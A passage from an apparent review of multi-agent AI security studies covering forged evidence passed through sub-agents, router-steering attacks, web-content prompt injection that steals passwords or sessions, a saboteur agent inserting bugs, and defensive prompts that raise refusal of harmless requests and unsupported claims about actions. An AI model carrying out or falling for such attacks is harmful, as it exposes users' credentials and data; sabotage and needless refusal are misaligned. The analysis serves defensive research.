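The clean-store control used simple questions with two possible answers. On harder searches, delegation can lose information even when there is no attack and both agents run on the same model. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked four models for facts such as books' publication years and countries' economic growth. Each model either searched the web itself or sent every item to a copy of itself and saw only the copy's final answer.

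For facts from before the models' training data ended, the single agent and the delegating system both averaged 77 percent accuracy. For newer facts, the single agent scored 75 percent and the delegating system 66 percent. The effect of delegation varied widely by model. GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth figures fell from 89 to 35 percent, while Qwen3-30B did better with delegation in six of eight comparisons.

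Delegation can lose information when a website blocks access. In these cases, single agents still got about 73 percent of the affected items right, compared with 54 percent under delegation. A single agent sees the error and can try elsewhere, but an orchestrator learns of it only if the sub-agent mentions it. Telling sub-agents to report such failures brought only limited gains.

Information also gets lost when an orchestrator delegates to a sub-agent. In one case, GPT-5 received a question about a 2026 novel, mistook the title for a song's, and asked its sub-agent when the song came out. The sub-agent gave the song's year correctly, so the user got the wrong year for the novel. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) reports that in 29 of 292 software builds, the orchestrator had a required detail but never passed it to the coding sub-agent. On compliance-review tasks, those builds scored 0.18 on average,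 compared with 0.44 for the other builds.

Giving every agent the same strong model therefore removes the weak reader, but sub-agents still hand their findings to another agent. In the forgery tests, this handover alone did almost no harm. It may do more harm when the useful evidence is something a sub-agent tends not to mention, such as a failed search.

### Whether a system is only as safe as its weakest member

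Wang and Mannby conclude that a system's safety "largely tracks the minimum of all models within the system". Their annotation results fit this fairly well. The weak readers alone failed on 22 facts in Claude Code and 58 in Codex, while the delegating systems failed on 20 and 44. The fit is poor for stacked forgeries, where Haiku alone failed on 136 facts but the system that relied on it failed on only 75. The orchestrator, or the different task of writing a summary, evidently prevented many of the errors.

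The results for individual facts also complicate the claim. If the system simply inherited its reader's mistakes, it should fail on the same facts that fooled the reader when it was tested alone. With stacked forgeries, the Claude Code system failed on 57 of the 136 facts that had fooled Haiku (42 percent) and 18 of the 44 that hadn't (41 percent). Only Codex's failures overlapped with its reader's more than chance would explain. Part of the reason for the weak overlap is that the models are inconsistent. Repeat measurements of the same fact disagreed 13 percent of the time. Testing the weak reader alone may give a rough idea of the system's failure rate, but it hardly predicts which attacks will succeed.

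A weak reader doesn't always make things worse. Delegation does the most damage when the strong model would have caught a forgery that the weak one misses. Codex resisted repetition completely, with or without its weaker reader. GPT-5.6-sol fell for 172 of the 180 correction notices when reading alone, so delegation could do little further harm. The paper reports two failures in 1,080 trials for strong models reading alone, but that figure covers only the four forgery tests in which they almost never failed.

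When a forgery fools a strong model, a different model may catch it, but a copy of the same model can't. Opus 5 resisted 149 of the correction notices and GPT-5.6-sol resisted 8, so Opus was right where Sol was wrong on at least 141 of the 180 facts. If both models had read the files, and the system had stopped whenever their answers differed, it would have caught the forgery in all of those cases. This is only an estimate, because the two models ran in different products. Once the forger removed the tells, however, Opus failed on 175 facts and Sol on all 180, so comparing their answers could have caught the forgery on at most five.

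### Why the weakest model depends on the channel

A ranking of models by safety also depends on how the false claim reaches them. In a simulation with 18 models, Wang and Mannby measured how often each model changed a correct answer after seeing a forged document, and how often it did so after another agent merely asserted the wrong answer. Models that changed their answers more often in one case tended to do so less often in the other. Spearman's rank correlation between the two rates was −0.76, where 1 means the rankings match and −1 means they are exactly reversed.

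Claude Sonnet 5 always changed its answer when given a forged document and never when given a bare assertion. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its answer 9 percent of the time for the document and 43 percent for the assertion. In a system with both models, Sonnet would be the weak member when the attacker forges documents, and Gemini would be when the attacker controls another agent that makes bare assertions.

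A plausible reason is that stronger models give more weight to evidence. They keep their answers when a contradiction is unsupported but change them when a document appears to justify it, which a forger can exploit. Llama-3.3-70B is an exception that mostly resisted both (5 and 13 percent), and the 18 models come from only six developers.

These rates seem inconsistent with the first table, because Opus 5 accepted the forged document 91 percent of the time in the simulation but almost never accepted an annotation or stacked forgery in Claude Code. The simulated agents had only the text in their prompts and no files to search. Opus may therefore have resisted the forgeries in Claude Code because it could look up other records and compare them.

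The label on a message also affects whether a model accepts it. Models accepted text presented as a sub-agent's tool result in 102 of 120 trials, but accepted identical text presented as a peer's message in 18 of 39. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 resisted the peer version entirely but accepted the same content from a sub-agent. A developer who tests an orchestrator only by having other agents argue with it could easily miss how readily it accepts tool results.

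### Getting the evidence back to the orchestrator

The most direct remedy is to show the deciding agent the source. The five aggregators made no errors in 780 trials when they had the original record, even though the workers were just as corrupted. In a related test, a supposed expert tried to convince 13 models of the wrong answer. Showing the models the source eliminated failures in all of them except GPT-3.5-turbo, which still failed on half the facts.

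The remedies also worked in a smaller test with real file searches. Without a defence, the delegating system failed in 15 of 40 trials. Requiring the sub-agent to quote the original record reduced this to 3, and warning that the store might be unreliable reduced it to 1. When the orchestrator read the record itself, the system had no failures. Forty trials are too few to rank these options, and even with zero failures the true failure rate could be several percent.

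A warning takes almost no effort to add, but it can make an orchestrator suspicious enough to reject good reports as well. Stojanovska and colleagues describe an orchestrator that dismissed a correct publication year because it misremembered the book. Having the orchestrator read everything avoids relying on a summary, but then delegation no longer saves work. A compromise is to delegate the search and have the orchestrator open only the few files that decide the answer.

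Checking a sub-agent's report is easier if it names its sources. *SearchSwarm* (2026), a design for research agents, requires sub-agents to attach a source link to every important conclusion because the orchestrator can't watch them work. But a sub-agent can accurately cite a forged file, so the orchestrator still has to open the link and compare the source with other records. Tools for tracing evidence through a whole system are also immature. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found no benchmark that tests the complete chain from source to final answer.

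An agent that can't check the source itself can partly make up for this by comparing several overlapping reports. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a listening agent chose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four scouts that each saw part of the situation. One scout lied at a set rate, and nobody warned the listener. Because the reports overlapped, the scout's lies eventually contradicted the others' reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. An orchestrator that relies on a single reader has no other reports to compare. Extra readers would help less if they all consulted the same forged file.

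Anthropic says that in Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier also reviews a sub-agent's work and final report before the orchestrator receives the report. The classifier applies rules about which actions to allow or block, so a statement that is merely false might well pass.

### Weak links among agents of equal strength

A system can have a weak link even when every agent runs on the same model, because agents see different parts of the task. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test framework called SafeAgents and uses it to compare five multi-agent designs with a single agent, all running on GPT-4o. Three of the designs are centralised under an orchestrator, and two are decentralised.

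The four benchmarks mostly contain harmful requests from the user, not forged evidence. RedCode contains requests to run dangerous code, SafeArena contains harmful tasks on copies of real websites, and AgentHarm covers harmful uses of tools. Agent Security Bench instead adds a malicious instruction to an innocent request. The table gives the percentage of attacks in which the system fully completed the harmful task.

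| Design | RedCode | Agent Security Bench | SafeArena | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 62.5 | 81.5 | 46.0 | 57.3 |
| Magentic-One (centralised) | 83.7 | 92.5 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| LangGraph (centralised) | 52.8 | 75.6 | 16.8 | 19.0 |
| OpenAI Agents (centralised) | 69.8 | 70.7 | – | – |
| Swarm (decentralised) | 73.0 | 99.0 | 15.9 | 65.9 |
| LangGraph (decentralised) | 24.5 | 84.0 | 17.6 | 27.6 |

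(The study did not report SafeArena results for OpenAI Agents. The table omits its AgentHarm figure because the published outcomes for that test add up to 113 percent.)

No design was safest everywhere, and the three centralised systems differed by up to 31 percentage points on the same benchmark. Arora and colleagues created a measure called Dharma to find out where each system failed. It uses another model, GPT-4.1, to sort runs by whether the planner, a sub-agent or no agent refused, and whether any refusal stopped the task.

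Some failures were in the program logic connecting the agents. On Agent Security Bench, the planner in OpenAI Agents refused or gave a warning in 44 percent of runs, and the system continued anyway. In 66 percent of LangGraph's runs, the planner produced no valid plan, and the system also continued. A stronger model would not necessarily fix either problem, but a rule to stop after a refusal or a missing plan would address both.

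Arora and colleagues also blame instructions that each cover only a small step. Magentic-One's orchestrator tells a sub-agent to open a page or click a button, and the sub-agent can't tell that the steps together are harmful. LangGraph gives its sub-agents larger parts of the task. On SafeArena, no agent objected in 66 percent of Magentic-One's runs, compared with 30 percent of LangGraph's.

The breakdown by stage supports this explanation less than the totals do. LangGraph's planner stopped 52 percent of the tasks before they reached any sub-agent, while Magentic-One's stopped 3 percent. Sub-agents in both systems stopped about a third of the tasks that got past the planner, so most of the gap between the systems came from the planners. The small instructions may still have done harm, since LangGraph's planner had probably removed the most obvious cases and its sub-agents stopped a similar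 share of harder ones.

Which position is weak can also depend on the model. With GPT-4o on AgentHarm, the planner in OpenAI Agents stopped 87 percent of the tasks. With the smaller Qwen3-30B in every role, the planner stopped 6 percent and the sub-agents stopped 59 percent. If a developer had tested GPT-4o and removed the sub-agents' checks as redundant, switching to Qwen would have left the system without its main protection.

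### Steering a request to the weaker model

With a router, an attacker may be able to bypass the strong model. Many routers estimate how likely the strong model is to give a better answer than the cheap one, and use the strong model only if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Because the estimate depends on the wording of the request, an attacker can add text that lowers it enough to send a harmful request to the cheap model, which is less likely to refuse.

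*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four routers that chose between GPT-4o and Mixtral-8x7B, both now old models. On the 250 harmful prompts used, GPT-4o without a router gave a harmful response 10.4 percent of the time and Mixtral 76 percent. Before the attack, each router sent about half the prompts to each model.

On the most vulnerable router, an attacker who could see the router's scores redirected to Mixtral 92.4 percent of the prompts that would have gone to GPT-4o. The share of harmful responses rose from 42.8 percent, about the average of the two models' rates, to 73.4 percent, nearly the rate of Mixtral, the weaker model. With 96.2 percent of all prompts now going to Mixtral, the weighted average for routers gives 0.962 × 76 + 0.038 × 10.4 = 73.5 percent, close to the observed figure.

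An attacker with no access to that router still raised the rate to 63.7 percent. The other three routers were harder to manipulate. Every attack redirected less than 45 percent of their prompts, and on one router some attacks slightly reduced the share going to the weaker model. Zhang and colleagues also trained a filter to recognise the added text. It detected more than 99 percent of the existing attacks and wrongly flagged under 2.5 percent of normal requests on average. Such a filter protects the routing decision but does not change the weaker model, so harmful requests that reach it through normal routing still succeed as often as before.

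## Raising every agent to a common level of safety

A multi-agent system can lose much of its strong model's protection if a weak model does the reading or if an attacker can steer requests to the weak model. The obvious remedy is to have no weak model. A developer can admit only agents that pass a test, run every role on the same strong model, or give all agents the same safety instructions and training.

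*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a strict admission test. Each agent receives scores on several dimensions of robustness, and its lowest score sets its tier, which limits the tasks it may take on. A high-tier agent can't pass a demanding task to an agent that doesn't qualify for it, and a chain of delegating agents has the tier of its lowest-tier agent. Suppose one agent scores 0.9 at resisting planted instructions and 0.4 at spotting forgeries, while another has the opposite scores. Each is rated 0.4, and so is the pair, which is sensible if the attacker needs to fool only one of them. If both had to examine the same input and agree, each would cover the other's weakness, but the pair's rating would still be 0.4.

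Using the same strong model for every agent is simpler. In Wang and Mannby's forgery tests, this brought failures back to about the level of the strong model reading alone. However, agents that share a model or training also share its flaws. Giving every agent the same safety instructions is even simpler, because a developer can paste one paragraph into each system prompt.

### Why the weakest agent comes first

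Suppose attacks on three agents succeed 40, 20 and 10 percent of the time, and the attacker always targets the weakest agent. Each unit of the developer's budget lowers one agent's rate by one percentage point. The table compares hardening the weakest agent first with splitting the budget evenly.

| Budget | Rates, weakest first (%) | Attacker's success, weakest first (%) | Attacker's success, even split (%) |
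|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40, 20, 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 | 20, 20, 10 | 20 | 33 |
| 30 | 15, 15, 10 | 15 | 30 |
| 40 | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 27 |

The first 20 units all go to the agent at 40 percent, because spending on the others wouldn't change the attacker's best option. Once two agents are level, improving only one of them achieves nothing, so the developer has to improve both together until they reach the third. After that, all three improve at the same pace. If some agents cost more to harden than others, the order stays the same, but the developer spends unequal amounts to reach equal rates.

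The argument for a common level of safety depends on successful attacks doing the same harm wherever they happen. In *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), attacks on workplace tasks succeeded least often, 31.7 percent of the time, but caused the second-highest loss per success. Making attacks equally likely to succeed against every agent would leave agents that do workplace tasks underprotected.

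It also assumes that an agent's success rate does not change with its role or the attack. Several experiments from 2026 cast doubt on this.

### One model in different positions

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and varied the agents' roles, communication and memory across 13 designs. They tested the designs on three benchmarks of harmful requests, covering web browsing (BrowserART), writing code (RedCode-Gen) and operating a desktop computer (OS-Harm). The attacker was simply a user asking for something harmful. The researchers used GPT-4o for every role in the main runs, and repeated some or all of those runs with each of five other models.

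A star is the hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which all communication goes through the orchestrator. In a chain, the agents pass work along in a fixed order, and in a mesh they hand tasks to one another with none in charge. An executor has all the tools, while a specialist has only some. When four specialists share the browser tasks, for example, one opens pages, one fills in forms, one scrolls and one clicks. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed.

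| Design | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Star, one executor | 5.0 | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| Star, two specialists | 38.0 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Star, four specialists | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Chain, four specialists | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Mesh, four specialists | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

On the browser tasks, the same model completed 5 percent of the harmful requests in one design and 38 percent in another. The mesh was slightly safer than a single agent for browsing, but it completed more than twice as many harmful coding tasks. The desktop results are less certain because there were only 44 tasks, so the gap between 4.5 and 15.9 percent is a difference of five tasks.

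Performance on legitimate browser tasks did not reveal the danger. The star with two specialists completed 95.2 percent of them, compared with 92.9 percent for the single agent.

Hagag and colleagues, like Arora and colleagues, suggest that specialists miss the harm because they receive only small steps, whereas each agent in a mesh receives the whole goal and can refuse. This can't fully explain the browser results, because much of the change happened before any specialist was involved. The orchestrator received the full request in every star design, yet it refused 94 percent of requests at the planning stage when it had one executor and only 40 percent when it had two specialists. Perhaps having to divide up a task makes a model less likely to check whether it should refuse.

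Memory made less difference. When agents on the coding tasks could see each other's full history, harmful completions rose from 17.5 to 23.8 percent in the star network and fell from 20.6 to 15.0 percent in the mesh network. Either change could be due to chance, since there were only 160 tasks.

These results show a weakness in admission tests that assess each model alone. Suppose a developer admits only models that complete at most 10 percent of the harmful tasks on the browser benchmark. Tested alone, Qwen3-VL passes at 9 percent, GPT-4o passes at 10, and Llama 70B fails at 27. With two specialists, all three complete between 38 and 42 percent. But GPT-5.4 completed 0 percent alone and at most 3 percent in any design, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 1 percent alone and at most 7. Testing models alone can therefore identify very strong ones, but a model that only just passes may be far weaker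 in its actual role. A developer can either set the ceiling well below the risk they are willing to accept or test each agent in the role it will have.

A low attack success rate can also reflect incompetence. On the desktop tasks, GPT-4o working alone completed two of the 44 harmful requests and the newer GPT-5.4 completed five, but GPT-4o could do only 2 percent of the legitimate desktop tasks, compared with 42 percent for GPT-5.4. Including unfinished attempts, GPT-4o took harmful actions in ten cases and GPT-5.4 in nine. Making a model more capable without making it more willing to refuse could therefore raise its attack success rate.

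### When capability helps the attacker

Capability matters differently when an attacker controls one of the agents. In *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, a workshop paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026) arranged five agents in a line, from a product manager to a tester, to write short Python programs. They then instructed the engineer, which writes the code, to insert subtle bugs such as swapped indices. All the agents in a run used the same model.

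In the basic version, the tester wrote a report but no agent acted on it. A second version added a fixer, an agent that could repair the code whenever the tester reported a problem. The table gives the percentage of the 164 problems in the HumanEval benchmark that each system solved. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

| Model | Honest engineer, no fixer | Saboteur, no fixer | Saboteur, with fixer |
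|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 0.8B | 23.2 | 23.2 | 23.2 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 84.1 | 81.7 | 84.8 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 91.5 | 70.7 | 92.1 |
| Qwen 3.5, 27B | 97.6 | 43.9 | 97.0 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 84.1 | 56.7 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 84.1 | 60.4 | 81.1 |

Without a fixer to check the code, moving from the 9B Qwen model to the 27B one made the sabotaged system much worse, because the larger model was better at following the order to insert bugs. The smallest model did no damage, probably because it was too weak to follow it. With a fixer, the same upgrade made the system more secure, and the 27B system lost only one problem out of 164.

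The fixer caught the sabotage even though it ran on the same model as the saboteur. A uniform team could check itself here because the attacker had changed only one agent's instructions. If the attack had exploited a flaw in the model, such as a tendency to accept a certain kind of forgery, the fixer would probably have had the same flaw.

The saboteur followed a fixed script, and nobody attacked the tester or the fixer. An attacker who could choose which agent to control would do better to pick the one that edits the code last. McAllister and colleagues tested no model above 27 billion parameters, and they expect subtle bugs to be harder to find in large codebases than in these short exercises.

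More capable models can also be easier to fool. Liu, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Paradox*, found that as the agents reporting to a manager became more capable, the average success rate of harmful requests disguised as plausible professional stories rose from 18.4 to 63.9 percent. Wang and Mannby found that weaker readers are fooled more often, but a careful reader could catch most of the forgeries they used by checking other records. A convincing story may come with nothing to check it against, and a model that understands it better may find more reasons to believe it.

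If that is right, greater capability helps a model resist an attack when the available evidence exposes it, but hurts when the attack is itself the best evidence. Opus 5's near-total failure on the correction notices that contained no clues to the attack fits this explanation. A proper test would run both kinds of attack on the same models.

An agent's safety is therefore hard to sum up in one number. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) similarly objects to giving each agent a single trust score based on its past behaviour, because such a score misses an agent that cooperates well but is often wrong.

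### The same instructions for every agent

Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, tested whether identical safety instructions protect different models equally. They built a web assistant from seven agents, including a dispatcher, a credential manager that holds the user's passwords, and specialists in shopping, social media and files. In the hardened version, they put the same safety rules in every agent's prompt, such as an order to ignore instructions in web pages. They also gave these rules to a single-agent version with the same tools. The attacker controlled only website content.

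One attack used a fake Amazon sign-in page to steal a password. Another persuaded two agents to keep delegating a task to each other until the software crashed. The table gives the success rates against the seven-agent system, each based on 12 trials.

| Model | Phishing, before (%) | Phishing, hardened (%) | Loop, before (%) | Loop, hardened (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 8 |
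| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 75 | 83 | 67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 58 | 58 | 42 |

Before hardening, Sonnet 4.5 was the model most vulnerable to the loop. The added rules made it less vulnerable to the loop than either GPT model, but it still gave away the password every time. The rules also widened the spread of rates among the three models vulnerable to the loop, from 58–100 percent to 8–67 percent. Giving agents the same rules is therefore a poor way to make them equally strong. A developer who wants equal rates has to measure the results and give extra protection to the agents that are still weak.

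Some of these changes may be noise. Each GPT model improved by only two trials out of 12 against the loop, whereas Sonnet 4.5 went from 12 failures to one. The phishing test was also unusually hard to pass because the user had told the assistant to follow the link.

In a third attack, a forum post offered a fake fix for a checkout error and led agents to upload the user's login session to the attacker. With the safety rules, the attack never succeeded against three of the four models working as single agents, but the seven-agent system blocked it completely with only one of the models. Single agents with the rules often stopped before they reached the malicious post, while the multi-agent systems reached it almost as often as they had without the rules. Malla and Siby think no agent in the group had enough context to recognise the danger.

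Some of the apparent resistance was accidental. Of 26 failed attacks on multi-agent systems running on GPT models, 22 failed because an agent acted as if it lacked a tool that it had. As with the desktop tasks, fixing an ordinary fault could make the system easier to attack.

### What hardening costs in cooperation

An agent that is more suspicious of attackers may also refuse reasonable requests from other agents. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, AAAI 2025) measured this in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. After the agents had begun their normal work, the researchers sent one of them a malicious message intended to cause an explosion. The agents often passed the instruction on in their own words, so it could reach the agent that controlled the laboratory robot.

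The researchers gave every agent the same defence, either an instruction to beware of suspicious messages or a false memory of having safely handled one, which they called a vaccine. Each defence had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also tries to stop the attack from spreading. They separately tested how often agents accepted unusual but harmless requests. The table averages the results over several OpenAI models from 2024.

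| Defence | Runs with no explosion (%) | Harmless requests accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 87.1 |
| Passive instructions | 87.2 | 52.3 |
| Active instructions | 87.8 | 60.7 |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| Active vaccine | 90.0 | 87.6 |

The instructions prevented about 11 more explosions per 100 runs, but they also led agents to refuse many more harmless requests. These refusals could severely disrupt a task that passes through several agents. If three agents in a row each had to accept an unusual but harmless request, and they decided independently, it would get through 66 percent of the time without a defence and 22 percent of the time with active instructions.

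The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had the sharpest trade-off. Active instructions raised its share of safe runs from 80.6 to 100 percent but cut its acceptance of harmless requests from 91.7 to 16.7 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo got worse on both measures, with safe runs falling from 86.1 to 66.7 percent. As in Malla and Siby's experiment, the effect of the same text varied widely between models.

The vaccines barely reduced cooperation on average, so hardening doesn't always make agents less helpful. But the passive vaccine did nothing for GPT-4o mini, which allowed the explosion in half of the runs with or without it. The experiment also measured cooperation only roughly, by whether agents accepted odd requests, and didn't test whether the defended laboratory got less work done. The OpenClaw experiment did measure completed work, and filters and policy checks reduced it only slightly.

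Safety measures may have drawbacks besides refusals. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* reports that defensive prompts reduced successful attacks but led agents to make more unsupported claims about their actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that monitoring requires agents to communicate in a form that people can read, although agents may be able to coordinate more efficiently in compressed formats that people can't read.

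### Who pays when agents have different owners

The cases so far have involved a single developer who controls the whole budget. When a company's agent works with a supplier's, each owner pays to harden its own agent, but both owners can suffer if either agent fails. Economists have studied this problem as the provision of a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three ways individual contributions can combine. Protection depends on the sum of all contributions in the total-effort case, on the smallest contribution in the weakest-link case, and on the largest in the best-shot case. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied these cases to computer systems. In his model, each owner chooses the effort that maximises its own expected benefit minus cost.

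Suppose a bank and a software supplier connect their agents, and an attacker can break the joint system through either one. A break would cost the bank $900,000 and the supplier $100,000. Each owner can harden its agent in up to three steps, at $15,000 per step. The less hardened agent determines the probability of a break, so a step lowers that probability only if both owners take it. The table gives the expected saving from each step.

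| Step taken by both | Break probability | Saving to bank | Saving to supplier | Combined saving | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% → 20% | $180,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 | $30,000 |
| Second | 20% → 10% | $90,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Third | 10% → 5% | $45,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 |

The two companies together would benefit from taking all three steps. But the supplier stops after the first, because the second would cost it $15,000 and save it only $10,000. The bank is willing to take all three, but it also stops after the first because hardening only its own agent any further would be wasted. The break probability therefore stays at 20 percent instead of falling to 5. In Varian's terms, the owner with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the system's reliability.

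The bank could solve the problem by paying the supplier. Two more steps would cost the supplier $30,000 and save it $15,000, so the bank would have to pay it at least $15,000. The bank would save $135,000 and spend $30,000 on its own agent, leaving $105,000 to cover the payment.

The problem arises because the companies have unequal stakes. If each stood to lose $500,000, the third step would save each $25,000, and both would take it. More generally, Varian shows that any number of identical owners can reach the best level of protection in the weakest-link case. When their costs differ, adding owners makes the system less reliable, because it is more likely to include an owner who finds protection expensive.

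Even willing owners may fail to harden their agents. If the bank expects the supplier to do nothing, hardening its own agent is pointless, and the same is true for the supplier, so both may do nothing and leave the break probability at 40 percent. Varian finds that this problem disappears if one owner acts first and the other can see what it did. In the example, the bank could openly take the first step and the supplier would follow, although hardening would still stop there.

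When safety depends on total effort, as when several companies contribute to a shared filter, free riding is a bigger problem. In Varian's model, the owner with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, and still does too little because it ignores the other owners' losses. His best-shot case gives the same result. Hirshleifer concluded that, compared with the total-effort case, underinvestment tends to be milder in the weakest-link case and worse in the best-shot case. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports that experiments strongly confirmed the theory's predictions that people would free ride least under weakest-link and most under best-shot.

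When a system requires every agent to agree before it acts, one strong agent can be enough to stop an attack. This makes the system close to the best-shot case, in which security depends on the strongest defender. The rule protects the system from a weak agent but also gives that agent's owner less reason to improve it.

Legal liability can change these incentives. According to Varian, simply making owners pay for failures is generally not enough in the weakest-link case. He proposes a negligence rule, under which an owner pays for the other party's losses only if that owner fell below a set standard of care. If the standard in the example were all three steps and the bank met it, a supplier that stopped after one or two would face the full $1 million loss from a break. The second step would then save the supplier $100,000. The third would save it $95,000, because a supplier that meets the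 standard bears only its own losses. Each step costs $15,000, far less than either saving. A contract could use an admission test as the standard, but the test would have to measure each agent in the role it will play.

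## How separately built models come to share weaknesses

Two companies that harden their agents to the same standard can leave those agents open to the same attack, even if the companies have never shared code. Software engineers met this problem decades ago, when they tried to make programs more reliable through N-version programming. In this method, separate teams write programs from one specification, all the programs run on each input, and a majority vote decides the output. The method depends on the programs rarely failing on the same inputs.

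### The same program, written many times

In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 student programmers at two universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, without talking to the others. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before it ran on a million random ones. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and a few kinds of mistake, mostly in the geometry, caused most of the shared failures.

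Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 models and asked for the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On the million random cases, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. At least two programs failed on the same case 429 times, whereas 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently.

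Many of the faulty programs contained the same mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. The smallest circle that contains the points can be smaller than this one, so the programs sometimes gave the wrong answer.

Ron and colleagues then tried every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote, which they consider strong evidence that the method is useful. But the published counts suggest that voting was much worse at removing failures that many programs shared than at removing others. The counts closely match what would happen if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 cases. A group of three would then fail on those cases whenever it contained at least two of the 18, as 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups do. These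 shared failures alone would produce an average of 130.96 failures, close to the reported 130.99.

If that account is right, voting removed nearly all the failures peculiar to one program, including those of the worst program, which contributed more than half of the single-program average. Voting was much less effective against the shared mistake. The chance of having it was 37.5 percent for a program picked at random and still 31 percent for a majority of three.

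Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used a much wider range of tasks, with 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed basic tests, then simulated votes among the rest. Single programs passed every test for a problem 88% of the time, compared with 91% for votes among five programs.

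They also calculated how much voting would have gained if programs with the same failure rates had failed independently. The table shows what fraction of that gain voting actually achieved.

| What varied | Three versions, same | Three versions, different | Five versions, same | Five versions, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
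| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most, and changing the prompt barely mattered. Which models were combined also made a large difference. Voting among five versions from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 69 percent of the possible gain, the most of any pair, but no combination was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone.

Failures that looked different often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs relied on totals such as the size of a grid when the answer depended on how its values were arranged. Comparing failures on a fixed set of tests can therefore make programs look more diverse than they are. An attacker who understood the shared mistake could write inputs that defeat most of the programs.

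### Agreement on wrong answers

Language models also tend to give the same wrong answers to exam questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time, but the average pair agreed 60 percent of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, random choice would give 12.7 percent agreement, but the average pair agreed 42.3 percent of the time.

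More accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared companies and architectures. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

The same study examined a worry that Kleinberg and Raghavan raised in 2021 about employers who all rely on the same algorithm. In a simulation, each of 20 firms ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 percent or so expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of the agreement among the rankings may be legitimate, because the firms were all filling the same job and some applicants suited it better than others.

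*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposed CAPA, a measure of similarity between models that corrects for accuracy, since two accurate models will often agree because both are right. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that two models give the same answer if each draws it from the probabilities it assigns to the options. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what independent models with the same accuracy would reach. CAPA is (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), so it is 0 when two models agree only as much as independent ones would, and its maximum is 1.

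Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. In the coding study, by contrast, stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that the strongest models avoid simple errors that weaker ones share. Whether more capable models fail more alike therefore seems to depend on the task, and perhaps on whether researchers count any shared failure on a question or only identical wrong answers.

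### Data, design and conversation

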